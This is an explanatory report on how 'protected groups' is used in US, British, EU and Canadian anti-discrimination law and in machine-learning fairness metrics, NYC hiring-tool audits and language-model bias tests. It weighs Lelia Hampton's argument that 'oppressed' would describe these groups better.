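# "Protected Groups" in Anti-Discrimination Law and Machine Learning Fairness, and Whether the Label Hides Oppression

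## What a protected group is in law and where the idea came from

A protected group, or protected class, is a set of people whom anti-discrimination law shields from unfavorable treatment based on a trait they share, such as race, sex, religion, age or disability. Researchers who measure fairness in machine learning borrowed the term from the law. In *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression* (2021), the computer scientist Lelia Marie Hampton objected that these people are not protected, that the label does nothing to improve their circumstances, and that "oppressed" would describe them better. This report considers whether she is right that the label hides something, and whether another word would show it.

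The legal phrase "protected group" has a wide sense and a narrow one. A protected characteristic is a trait that the law forbids using as the basis for certain decisions. Everyone has a race, a sex and an age, so in the wide sense everyone belongs to several protected groups. The narrow sense covers only the groups that usually fare worse, such as women but not men, and Black people but not white people. Kong (2022) describes the narrow sense in research on algorithmic fairness, where "protected" means marginalized groups and "unprotected" means privileged ones. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, avoids choosing between these senses by referring to traits. Its sixtieth-anniversary report (EEOC, 2025) lists the "protected bases": race and color, national origin, religion, sex, pregnancy, sexual orientation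 and gender identity, age, disability, and genetic information.

### Discrimination, disadvantage and oppression

Discrimination is something a person or an organization does. *Discrimination*, Anthony Sangiuliano's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a generic definition in which an act discriminates when it disadvantages somebody because of a trait that person has. The harm can be small and brief. Sangiuliano imagines an employer who fires a woman out of dislike for women. The firing is still discriminatory even though she then finds a better-paid job.

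A disadvantaged group has less money, schooling or health than others, whatever the cause. The gap can outlast all the discrimination that helped create it. Suppose a state ran bad schools for Black children for decades and then stopped. Adults who had attended those schools would still lose jobs to better-educated applicants, even if the employers never considered race.

Theorists of oppression use the word to mean a system. The philosopher Marilyn Frye, in *Oppression* (1983), compared it to a birdcage. Someone who examines the wires one at a time cannot see why the bird doesn't fly around them, because no wire would hinder it by itself. Someone who steps back can see that the wires together hold the bird in. Oppressed people often face what Frye calls double binds, situations in which each of the few available options carries a penalty. A woman who smiles as expected goes unnoticed, but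 if she doesn't smile, others may find her bitter or "difficult", and she can lose a job as a result. Frye did not count misery alone as oppression, and she rejected the claim that men are oppressed too because they cannot cry.

Her image is relevant to the law because a court hearing a discrimination suit usually examines one wire. It considers whether this employer wronged this applicant, and it seldom has reason to look into the applicant's school, landlord or doctor.

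Iris Marion Young's essay *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), first published in 1988, describes five conditions, any one of which is enough to make a group oppressed. Young thought no single definition would fit all the groups that American social movements called oppressed. Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labor to the benefit of another. Marginalization happens to people the labor market cannot or will not use, and Young thought it perhaps the most dangerous of the five. Powerlessness means taking orders and rarely having the right to give them. Under cultural imperialism, a dominant group's outlook is treated as normal and everyone else as a deviation from it. Violence includes group members' constant knowledge that strangers may attack them for belonging to the group.

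The groups Young considers oppressed are not always the ones the law protects. She writes that Roman Catholics in the United States are a distinct social group that is no longer oppressed, but a Catholic can still sue an employer who rejects them for being Catholic. She considers working-class people oppressed, but the EEOC's list does not include class. In her view, new laws alone cannot end structural oppression, because the major economic, political and cultural institutions keep reproducing it.

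People who use the word "oppression" disagree about what it means. In its older sense it meant tyranny, and Young conceded that many Americans would apply it to South Africa under apartheid but not to their own country. Philosophers also disagree about whether oppression must be intended. Hampton describes oppressive systems as intentional, the work of a group whose interests they serve. Young thinks well-meaning people can keep such a system going by doing their jobs and living their lives, although it always privileges another group over the oppressed one. There is also disagreement about what makes oppression wrong. Khader, in *Why is Oppression Wrong*, rejects the common idea that the wrong lies in lost freedom, an idea she finds traces of in both Frye and Young. Ordinary upbringing restricts everybody, men as much as women, so a theory built on lost freedom must either leave out the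 structural cases or condemn an implausibly large share of all socialization. Khader explains the wrong in terms of equality instead. *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* criticizes the idea of a social group on which Young's theory depends, and calls her categories arbitrary and inconsistent. Two people can thus accept the same figures on wages and arrests and still disagree about whether they show oppression, which makes the word hard to use in a statute.

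### From a footnote to the Civil Rights Act

American judges had begun to think about vulnerable groups well before the civil rights statutes, and accounts usually start with the Supreme Court's *United States v. Carolene Products Co* (1938). Congress had banned the interstate shipment of "filled" milk, which is skimmed milk with vegetable fat added. Justice Harlan Stone upheld the ban on the principle that judges should generally defer to legislatures about economic regulation. In the opinion's fourth footnote, he suggested a possible limit to this deference. Minorities can ordinarily look after themselves through politics, by voting and bargaining like anyone else, but "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" may block that route, and judges might then have to examine legislation more closely (reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *United States v. Carolene Products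 Co*).

Under the footnote, a group's circumstances gave it a claim on the judges' attention when hostility had cut it off from the normal means of defending itself. Stone put this tentatively, writing that the Supreme Court did not need to settle the matter in a case about milk. Only four of the nine justices, including Stone, joined the part of the opinion that contained the footnote. Two took no part in the case, one dissented, another agreed only with the result, and Justice Hugo Black, as Strauss notes in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete*, joined the rest of the opinion but not that part.

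The Court began to treat racial distinctions in law as "suspect" a few years later, in cases about wartime restrictions on Japanese Americans, though it upheld the restrictions. Judges eventually developed three levels of review. A law that sorts people by race or national origin must be necessary to a compelling government interest, a test called strict scrutiny. A law that sorts them by sex must be closely related to an important interest. For most other distinctions, including age and disability, a rational basis is enough. In deciding which level applies to a group, the Court has considered the group's history of mistreatment, whether its trait is visible or unchangeable, and whether it can defend itself politically, but the Court has never held that any combination of these factors is necessary or sufficient.

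Lawyers use both "suspect class" and "suspect classification", and the two terms have different implications. A suspect class is a set of people, like Stone's minorities, while a suspect classification is a way of sorting people, such as by race. A statute that sorts by race uses a suspect classification whichever race it favors.

Constitutional rules of this kind bind governments. For private employers, the decisive change was Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. An employer may not fire or refuse to hire any individual "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". This wording lists traits without naming any group or using the phrase "protected class".

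The people who debated the bill often talked about groups. Its supporters mainly wanted to end discrimination against Black Americans, and according to *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022), those present at its beginnings saw it as transformative economic legislation as well as a ban on prejudice. When the House of Representatives added sex to the list, the amendment's most vocal supporters there presented it as a safeguard for white women, according to Mayeri's *Intersectionality and Title VII*. They argued that employers afraid of race suits would otherwise prefer Black women to white women. Pauli Murray, a Black lawyer and civil rights veteran, made a different argument for the amendment in a memorandum that circulated in Congress and the Johnson administration in April 1964. Murray warned that without it, both Black and white women would continue to suffer discrimination, since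 a Black woman can hardly tell whether an employer rejected her for her race or her sex. The law as passed refers to "sex", which covers men too.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

An employer can break Title VII in two ways. One is disparate treatment, roughly what Europeans call direct discrimination, which means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, by Andrew Altman, gives an example from 2002, when an employee of a bar in a Romanian town refused to serve several Roma men and pointed to a sign saying that the bar did not serve Roma. A rule that never mentions a group can also be disparate treatment if its makers chose it to exclude that group, as Southern states did with literacy tests for voters.

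In *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the US Supreme Court set out how a worker could prove a discriminatory motive that the employer denies. Percy Green, a Black mechanic, was laid off by the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas and then protested against its treatment of Black workers. When he applied again, the company rejected him. The Court held that someone in his position should first show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer then has to offer a legitimate reason, and the worker can try to show that the reason is a pretext.

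Showing membership of a group had become the first step in a case under a statute that names no groups. The Court had said that the steps would vary with the facts, and lower courts adapted them to women, religious believers and older workers, commonly by asking whether the plaintiff was "a member of a protected class". Some also demanded extra evidence from members of majority groups, until the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* in 2025. It is unclear which court or agency first used the phrase. Judges in ordinary injury cases had long asked whether a plaintiff belonged to the class of persons whom a safety statute was meant to protect, and employment lawyers may have shortened that wording, though this is a guess. The phrase was in use by 1980, when Michael Evan Gold, in an article that Mayeri quotes, wrote of sex being "added as a protected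 class". Gold's wording calls sex a class, as lawyers still do, although strictly sex is a trait and women are a class.

Disparate impact, which is roughly what European law calls indirect discrimination, does not require a discriminatory motive. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its Black workers in the lowest-paid department of one of its plants. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company stopped openly barring them from the other departments, but anyone who wanted a better job there now needed a high-school diploma, passing scores on two written tests, or both, depending on the job and when the company had hired them. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black workers without finding that the company had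 intended these rules to harm them. It held that a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable relation to job performance is unlawful, whatever the employer's intent. The company had not shown that either requirement measured the ability to do the work, and Black workers fared worse on both, having received an inferior education in the state's segregated schools.

The European Court of Human Rights words the standard differently, requiring a legitimate aim and means proportionate to it. Altman points out that all these tests require a justification for a disproportionate effect on certain groups, but not on others, such as people with long toenails. US agencies later adopted the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for how large a gap between groups should raise suspicion, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered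 federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate impact, but the order left the statute in place and private parties could still sue.

*Griggs* is about as close as American employment law comes to treating barriers as connected, like the wires of Frye's cage. The written tests were a barrier because of the schools, but the remedy changed only the company's requirements and left the schools as they were. Not every theorist of oppression welcomes the doctrine. Altman reports that Young wanted to reserve "discrimination" for deliberate and explicit exclusion, because she thought extending the word to outcomes confused it with oppression. On that view, anti-discrimination law deals with one kind of wrong, and discussing the larger wrong of oppression requires a different vocabulary.

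### Laws that cover one side only

Title VII protects people on both sides of each trait it covers, so a man can sue over sex discrimination and a white worker over race discrimination. Congress deliberately made other statutes protect only one side. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 covers people aged 40 and over, so a 30-year-old whom an employer considers too young has no claim under it. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court held that workers in their forties also have no claim when an employer favors older workers. The Court reasoned that Congress had been concerned about employers who prefer younger workers and had no evidence before it that favoring older workers was harming younger ones.

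Disability law is one-sided in the same way. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, which often means treating them differently from everyone else. Since 2008 it has also expressly barred people from suing on the ground that they were discriminated against for not having a disability. "Protected group" is an exact description here, because Congress specified the people as well as the trait. Oddly, courts apply only the weakest constitutional review to discrimination against these groups, so their stronger protection comes from statutes.

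### Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain's Equality Act 2010 uses the term "protected characteristics" and lists nine: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. The term refers to traits rather than groups of people, and most of the protections apply whichever form of the trait a person has. For example, a twenty-five-year-old applicant whom an employer rejects as too young can bring a claim, although the employer may try to justify the decision. Disability is an exception, since the Act permits employers to treat disabled people better than others, and the marriage provision doesn't protect single people. Public bodies must also have due regard, when they make decisions, to the need to reduce disadvantages connected with most of these characteristics, even where nobody has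 discriminated.

European Union law uses the term "grounds," and the treaties allow the Union to legislate against discrimination on six of them: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, and sexual orientation. The 2015 Bulgarian case *CHEZ* showed that a claimant need not belong to the group that a measure targets. An electricity company had put its meters on poles in a mostly Roma district, six or seven meters up and too high for customers to read, while placing them at a normal height elsewhere. A shopkeeper in the district who was not Roma complained. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on ethnic discrimination could cover her, since she suffered the same treatment as her Roma neighbors. She might have had no case under a rule that required her to belong to a protected class.

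Canada's judges give the most weight to a group's actual position. Section 15 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which binds governments, lists grounds much like those elsewhere, and judges have added others by analogy, including citizenship and sexual orientation. The section also expressly permits programs meant to improve the conditions of disadvantaged people. A claimant must show that a law draws a distinction on one of the grounds, in its wording or in its effects, and that it imposes a burden or withholds a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens disadvantage. In *Fraser v. Canada* (2020), three women in the federal police had shared jobs while their children were small. The pension rules did not let them buy back full credit for the hours they had given up, though officers returning from suspension or unpaid leave could. The rules did not mention sex,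 but the job-sharers were overwhelmingly women, most of them with young children, and the Supreme Court of Canada found that the rules perpetuated a long-standing economic disadvantage of women.

Claimants still lose under this test. In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), the same court rejected, by five votes to four, an Indigenous woman's challenge to limits on when offenders may serve their sentences in the community. Nobody in the case disputed that Indigenous people are heavily overrepresented in Canadian prisons. The majority held that she had not shown that these particular limits created or contributed to a disproportionate impact, while the four dissenters thought she had. Even so, the judges were arguing about a group's circumstances as part of the legal test, although Canadian law still uses the vocabulary of grounds. A legal category can take account of people's actual circumstances without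 calling them oppressed, and to that extent the law need not lack what Hampton finds missing from the phrase "protected groups".

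## How fairness metrics and audits use protected groups

Canadian judges can examine a group's circumstances case by case. A program that checks thousands of decisions for bias needs something simpler, usually a table column that records each person's group. Computer scientists took the categories for this column from anti-discrimination law, but came to use "protected" in ways that courts don't.

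### From a legal ground to a column in a table

Computer scientists have borrowed from civil rights law since at least 2008, when Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini took their definition of discrimination from it in *Discrimination aware data mining*. Data mining is the search for patterns in large sets of records. If a lender trains a program on discriminatory past decisions, the program can learn to repeat them. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed that deleting the column for race or sex is not enough to prevent this, because other information can reveal a person's group.

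Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini's *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, a longer version of the same work, illustrates the point with redlining, the practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods. Suppose a lender gives a bad credit rating to 25 percent of people in New York but to 95 percent of those in one neighborhood, and census figures show that 80 percent of the neighborhood is Black. The lender's records don't include race. Of every 100 people in the neighborhood, 95 have a bad rating, and at most 20 of those 95 are not Black. So at least 75 of the 80 Black residents have a bad rating. That is at least about 94 percent, nearly four times the citywide rate.

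Under this method, the analyst chooses which groups to check. The examples include women and ethnic minorities, but also people in low-level jobs, whom US employment law does not cover as a group, and combinations such as older people with little money. A decision rule counts as "protective" if adding the group to its conditions raises the rate of bad outcomes by less than a factor that the analyst also chooses. If the factor is three, a lender's rule could give Black applicants bad ratings two and a half times as often as applicants in general and still count as "protective".

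In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues wrote of "protected and non-protected groups", using the term in its narrow sense. They worried, among other things, that a credit card company might use people's browsing histories to steer members of minorities toward worse offers. Their main proposal required a program to treat similar individuals similarly, using a public measure of how similar two people are for the task in question, rather than comparing groups. They thought that equal acceptance rates could conceal unfairness, since a business might deliberately accept the least suitable members of a protected group to make the rest look unsuitable.

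Comparing groups nevertheless became the standard method. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to ease of calculation and partly to its resemblance to the comparisons courts make in indirect discrimination cases. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) worked directly from the *Griggs* decision and the four-fifths rule. They coded the "minority" class as 0 and the "default" class as 1, so in most cases about sex, women would be 0 and men 1. They wrote that this was for convenience and implied no judgment about the people. When there were more than two races, they compared each with the default race because, they reasoned, legal thinking about discrimination was itself binary. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, by Hardt, Price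 and Srebro (2016), uses a "protected attribute" that is 0 or 1, and neither value stands for the disadvantaged group.

Grazioso and colleagues distinguish the legal category, which they call a protected ground, from the variable that represents it, which they call a sensitive attribute. The variable may be missing from the data or guessed from other information, and someone has to decide how many values it has. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) write in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that much of the research considers one attribute and two groups, one advantaged and one disadvantaged. They add that where no law specifies the attribute, researchers may choose one because of "specific histories of oppression". Even when such a history is the reason for including the attribute, the data records only each person's group, as a zero or a one.

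Fairness metrics still commonly reduce protected groups to one attribute with two values. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists twenty fairness measures, only three of which allow for several attributes at once. An audit that checks race and sex separately can miss a system that rejects mainly Black women, the problem Pauli Murray described to Congress in 1964. Checking every combination is difficult because each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, and many of them contain too few people for a reliable rate.

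Some researchers use a word other than "protected". Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, use "marginalized", and some software toolkits have their own terms. Carey and Wu also include a table of common terms with definitions from philosophy and computer science. The table's philosophical definition of oppression is a social system of barriers that disempowers people because of traits such as race, class or disability. The computer science definitions of oppression, justice and equality are left blank.

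### Three ways to compare two groups

Suppose an employer uses a program to choose among applicants from two groups, A and B, and hires a larger share of the applicants from A. Let D = 1 stand for a hire, Y = 1 for an applicant who is qualified, and G for the applicant's group. Then P(D = 1 | G = A) is the probability that an applicant from group A is hired, or in practice the share of A's applicants who are hired.

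Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires equal hiring rates:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity for two reasons. An employer can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the hiring rates match. And if the groups differ in the share of applicants who are qualified, it rules out hiring exactly the qualified ones, which they thought could hardly be discriminatory.

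The disparate impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides the lower by the higher:

P(D = 1 | G = B) / P(D = 1 | G = A)

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Under the four-fifths rule, US agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although they have since retreated from such cases. The official rule compares each group with the group that has the highest rate, so it can flag a process in which white applicants or men do worse. Feldman and colleagues always put the minority's rate in the numerator, so their version never flags a process because it disadvantages the majority. Papers also code the groups differently. Carey and Wu use 1 for the marginalized group, while Feldman and colleagues use 0, and copying a formula from one convention into the other without switching the labels turns a ratio of 0.75 into 1.33.

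Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, looks only at qualified applicants:

P(D = 1 | G = A, Y = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = B, Y = 1)

Equal opportunity requires that qualified applicants have the same chance of getting the job in either group. A stricter version, called equalized odds, also requires that unqualified applicants have the same chance in either group. A program that made no mistakes would pass both.

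These formulas use only the group, the decision and, for equal opportunity, the outcome. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious". An outsider can calculate them without seeing how the program works, which is useful when a company keeps its software secret. But two processes that most people would judge very differently can produce identical figures.

### The same hires under each measure

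The measures can disagree about one set of decisions. Suppose each group has 100 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 40 |
| Qualified applicants hired | 35 | 28 |
| Unqualified applicants hired | 5 | 2 |
| Hiring rate, all applicants | 40% | 30% |
| Hiring rate, qualified applicants | 70% | 70% |

The hiring rates differ, so demographic parity fails. The disparate impact ratio is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Equal opportunity holds, because the employer hired 70 percent of the qualified applicants in each group (35 out of 50 in A and 28 out of 40 in B). Equalized odds fails, since the employer hired 10 percent of A's unqualified applicants and about 3 percent of B's.

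Two more hires from group B would bring the ratio to exactly 0.8. If the employer picks two qualified people, 75 percent of B's qualified applicants get jobs and the two groups no longer have equal opportunity. If it picks two unqualified people, it passes both tests, though hardly anyone would call that the fairer choice.

The numbers in the example are also small. Even if both groups had the same chance of being hired, a gap of ten or more hires in either direction would occur about one time in six. Neither the ratio nor the 0.8 threshold accounts for this, although courts often ask whether a gap could be due to chance.

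A dispute of this kind became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black people were twice as likely as others to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that among defendants rated high risk, about the same proportion of each race was rearrested. Both statements were correct. When two groups have different rearrest rates, no program that makes errors can in general equalize both figures, so someone has to choose between them on other grounds.

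### What a metric leaves out of a legal claim

A low ratio would not settle a lawsuit against the employer in the example. Feldman and colleagues point out that disparate impact is not illegal in itself, because an employer can defend a requirement as a business necessity. In the United States, the workers can still win if they identify another practice that would serve the employer equally well and affect their group less, and the employer refuses to adopt it. Grazioso and colleagues conclude that statistical parity "neither establishes nor excludes discrimination". Under EU law, however, a disparity may be enough to require the employer to prove that it did not discriminate.

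Passing the ratio test does not decide a lawsuit either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black state employees challenged a written test that had kept them from promotion. The state replied that it had ultimately promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court allowed the claim anyway, because Title VII protects individuals, and their group's overall promotion rate did not help those whom the test had excluded. A ratio also can't show why an employer rejected a particular person, and a claim of disparate treatment depends on that reason. Confusingly, Bian and You list a metric named "disparate treatment" that compares a group's acceptance rate with the overall rate. Because it doesn't account for the reasons behind decisions, a lawyer would see it as a measure of disparate impact.

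Equal opportunity refers to qualifications, which makes it seem closer to the legal test, but its formula takes the definition of "qualified" as given. *Griggs* was a dispute over that definition. If an employer hired every man with a high-school diploma and nobody else, from applicants who matched North Carolina's figures in the 1960 census, it would hire 34 percent of the white men and 12 percent of the Black men, a ratio of about 0.35. If "qualified" means having a diploma, this employer satisfies equal opportunity because it hires every qualified man of either race, yet Duke Power lost its case over such a requirement.

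Mitchell and colleagues describe further choices that come before any formula. A metric covers only the people who applied, so it misses anyone a recruiter never contacted. It normally counts every rejection as equally harmful, though being denied a loan for college is worse than being denied one for a vacation. The outcome data may also be unreliable. If police arrest people of one race more readily for the same conduct, rearrest data will make that group look more criminal than it is. The metric therefore measures one barrier, a single wire in Frye's birdcage, using data that other barriers may have distorted.

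A legislature could decide which metric to use, as New York City did. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify how to measure it. These duties are due to apply to uses such as hiring from December 2027.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software, and it covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

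*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors have to calculate the share of each group's applicants whom the tool selected or, if the tool gives scores, the share who scored above the median. They then divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The result is the disparate impact ratio, here called the "impact ratio". The groups are the sex and race or ethnicity categories that US employers already report to the EEOC, and combinations of the two. Auditors therefore have to report results for Black women separately, which most fairness metrics don't require.

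The audits do not have to cover the other categories on the EEOC's list, including age, disability and pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues, citing earlier research on how the city wrote the rules, say that industry lobbying helped keep these out. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, since rates based on only a few people are unreliable. This often removes Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. The exclusion is statistically sensible, but it makes some of the country's most marginalized groups the most likely to be missing from the results.

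Local Law 144 also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects Black applicants at half the rate of white applicants complies by publishing the ratio, though it might then be sued under other laws. The hope was that publicity would push employers toward fairer tools and let applicants avoid the bad ones.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each as a keen applicant might. The students found audit reports from only 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because it applies only when a tool's output outweighs every other factor in a decision or overrules human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might have no such tool, might have concluded that its tool isn't covered,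 or might have kept an unflattering audit private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell how many of the employers without reports are breaking the law.

Some evidence suggests that employers held back bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said many tools on the market, possibly most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some also said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

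Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all the audits they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings differ less than they seem to, because one audit can contain more than twenty ratios. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from sex alone. In 41 percent of the comparisons that produced a low ratio, a group of applicants of color had a rate below four-fifths of a white group's. In the rest, there was no clear pattern in which group did badly.

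Flaws in the audits make these figures less reliable. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known. Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios where they could. In the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8, though the researchers considered this unlikely. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the share was 28 percent. Some audits used invented data, and in at least one the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

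Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency in charge, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which itself carries out bias audits under the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the comptroller's verdict that enforcement was "ineffective" and mentions faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers. The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Because the law relies on disclosure, the most important employers to catch are those that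 have not disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit. The department struggled most in these cases, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

The city has since promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Local Law 144 requires employers to report on protected groups, but the evidence is not yet good enough to tell whether it has reduced discrimination.

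### How language-model tests choose their groups

Most bias tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots, don't involve hiring decisions, so they have no hiring rate. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey mainly of work on English, describes two main kinds of test data. The first is pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, which researchers use to see whether the model treats the two differently. The second is opening phrases for the model to complete, and researchers check the completions for insults or stereotypes.

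The legal list is still the usual starting point. Gallegos and colleagues define a social group as people who share an identity trait, and their examples are the groups that US federal law protects. CrowS-Pairs, a 2020 set of about 1,500 sentence pairs, covers nine kinds of bias. These are based on the EEOC's list, though two of them, socioeconomic status and physical appearance, are not on it. BBQ, a 2022 set of questions, tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a passage doesn't contain the answer. It has the same nine categories, and Anthropic was still reporting BBQ scores for new models in 2025. Adding a category to these tests is easy because it requires neither a statute nor personal data about real applicants.

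Gallegos and colleagues define social bias as unequal treatment or outcomes that arise from "historical and structural power asymmetries", which is close to what Hampton means by oppression. Their formula for group fairness requires only that a statistic such as accuracy differ by no more than a small amount between any two groups, and it has no term for power or history. Critics object that such formulas treat groups as interchangeable. CrowS-Pairs is an exception, since it compares sentences about historically disadvantaged groups with sentences about advantaged ones, so its makers had to decide which groups counted as disadvantaged.

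## The view that the label hides oppression

Hampton objects to the phrase "protected groups" in one paragraph of a twelve-page paper for the 2021 meeting of FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. The rest of the paper explains her objection. She argues that software harms Black people, poor people, disabled people, trans people and many others because the institutions that build and use it already oppress them. Researchers who see such harm as a technical fault will look for a technical fix, but Hampton thinks some of the technology should not exist at all, including autonomous weapons and the risk scores that American judges use.

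Hampton imagines a world in which the police use an algorithm to target white men. A fairness metric would show a disparity, and the police could remove it by targeting people of color at the same rate. Hampton rejects that kind of fairness because she doesn't want the police to target anybody. Groups can have equal figures even when everyone is treated badly, and a researcher who only compares groups has no reason to ask whether the system should be used at all.

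### "Bias", "oppression" and "protected"

Hampton argues at greater length against another common phrase, "algorithmic bias". In her view, the word "bias" makes the harm sound like an accident or a side effect, so nobody seems responsible. She argues that it also draws attention away from the institutions behind the software and makes the results sound milder than they are. She also considers "discrimination" too weak.

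Hampton's alternative is "algorithmic oppression", a term she takes from *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) by Safiya Noble, who studies the internet and society. Noble wrote mainly about people of color, especially women. One of her examples was a Google search for "black girls", which around 2011 returned a lot of pornography. Hampton applies the term to everyone she regards as oppressed. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) had already used it for the way automated systems extend the unjust subordination of one social group and the privileging of another. Hampton observed that three years after Noble's book, many people working on the ethics of technology still preferred "algorithmic bias".

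To explain this, she quotes Marilyn Frye's remark that "oppression" is a strong word and that it "repels", but she ends the quotation early. Frye wrote "It repels and attracts", and went on to call the word "dangerously fashionable" and much misused. In this passage, Frye worries that people use the word so freely that it stops meaning anything.

Hampton cites a case, also cited by Carey and Wu, that shows what the word "bias" can leave out. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health care providers used to choose patients for extra care. The program used predicted medical costs to measure how sick patients were. Black patients faced more barriers to care and therefore cost less, so they made up only 17.7 percent of those selected. Correcting the error would have raised their share to 46.5 percent. The error did not require any intent to deny care to Black patients,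 and "bias" describes it well enough. But Hampton wants a word that also indicates why Black patients cost less.

She is less consistent about intention. She calls the harms an "intentional byproduct" of oppressive institutions, but also writes that intention matters less than what happens to people. The second position is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. It also weakens her case against the word "bias", because leaving out intention would then be a fairly minor omission.

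Hampton applies the same reasoning to "protected groups", a phrase that sounds kinder. She is Black and writes as one of the people the phrase describes. She asks who is protected, and answers that it is certainly not "us". She then asks who is supposed to do the protecting, and rules out the police and a state built on colonial settlement. She calls the label "a meaningless gesture although well-intentioned".

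### Four claims in one paragraph

A reader can accept some of the claims in Hampton's paragraph without accepting the others. One claim is that people in "protected" groups are not safe. She supports this with examples from earlier in the paper, such as advertising software that shows better-paid jobs to men more often than to women, and welfare agencies that use predictive programs on poor people. Hardly anyone who works on fairness would deny that such things happen, but there is disagreement about whether calling a group "protected" implies that its members are safe from them.

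She also claims that the label does not change anyone's circumstances. That is true, as it is of almost any label. Calling people oppressed would not raise their wages either. The claim is a serious criticism only if the laws behind the label are also ineffective, or if researchers use respectful terms as a substitute for doing something useful.

Hampton says explicitly that the word "bias" hides who causes the harm. For "protected groups", readers have to infer this from her question about who is doing the protecting. "Protected" suggests a protector, most naturally the state, but in many of her examples the state does the harm. "Oppressed" doesn't name a culprit either, but it will probably make readers wonder who or what is oppressing the group, which "protected" probably won't.

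Lastly, Hampton claims that "oppressed" would be a more accurate word than "protected", but that depends on the group. Young thought that American Catholics were no longer oppressed, although the law still protects them. Researchers would therefore have to consider each group's situation before replacing "protected" with "oppressed", which Hampton might welcome.

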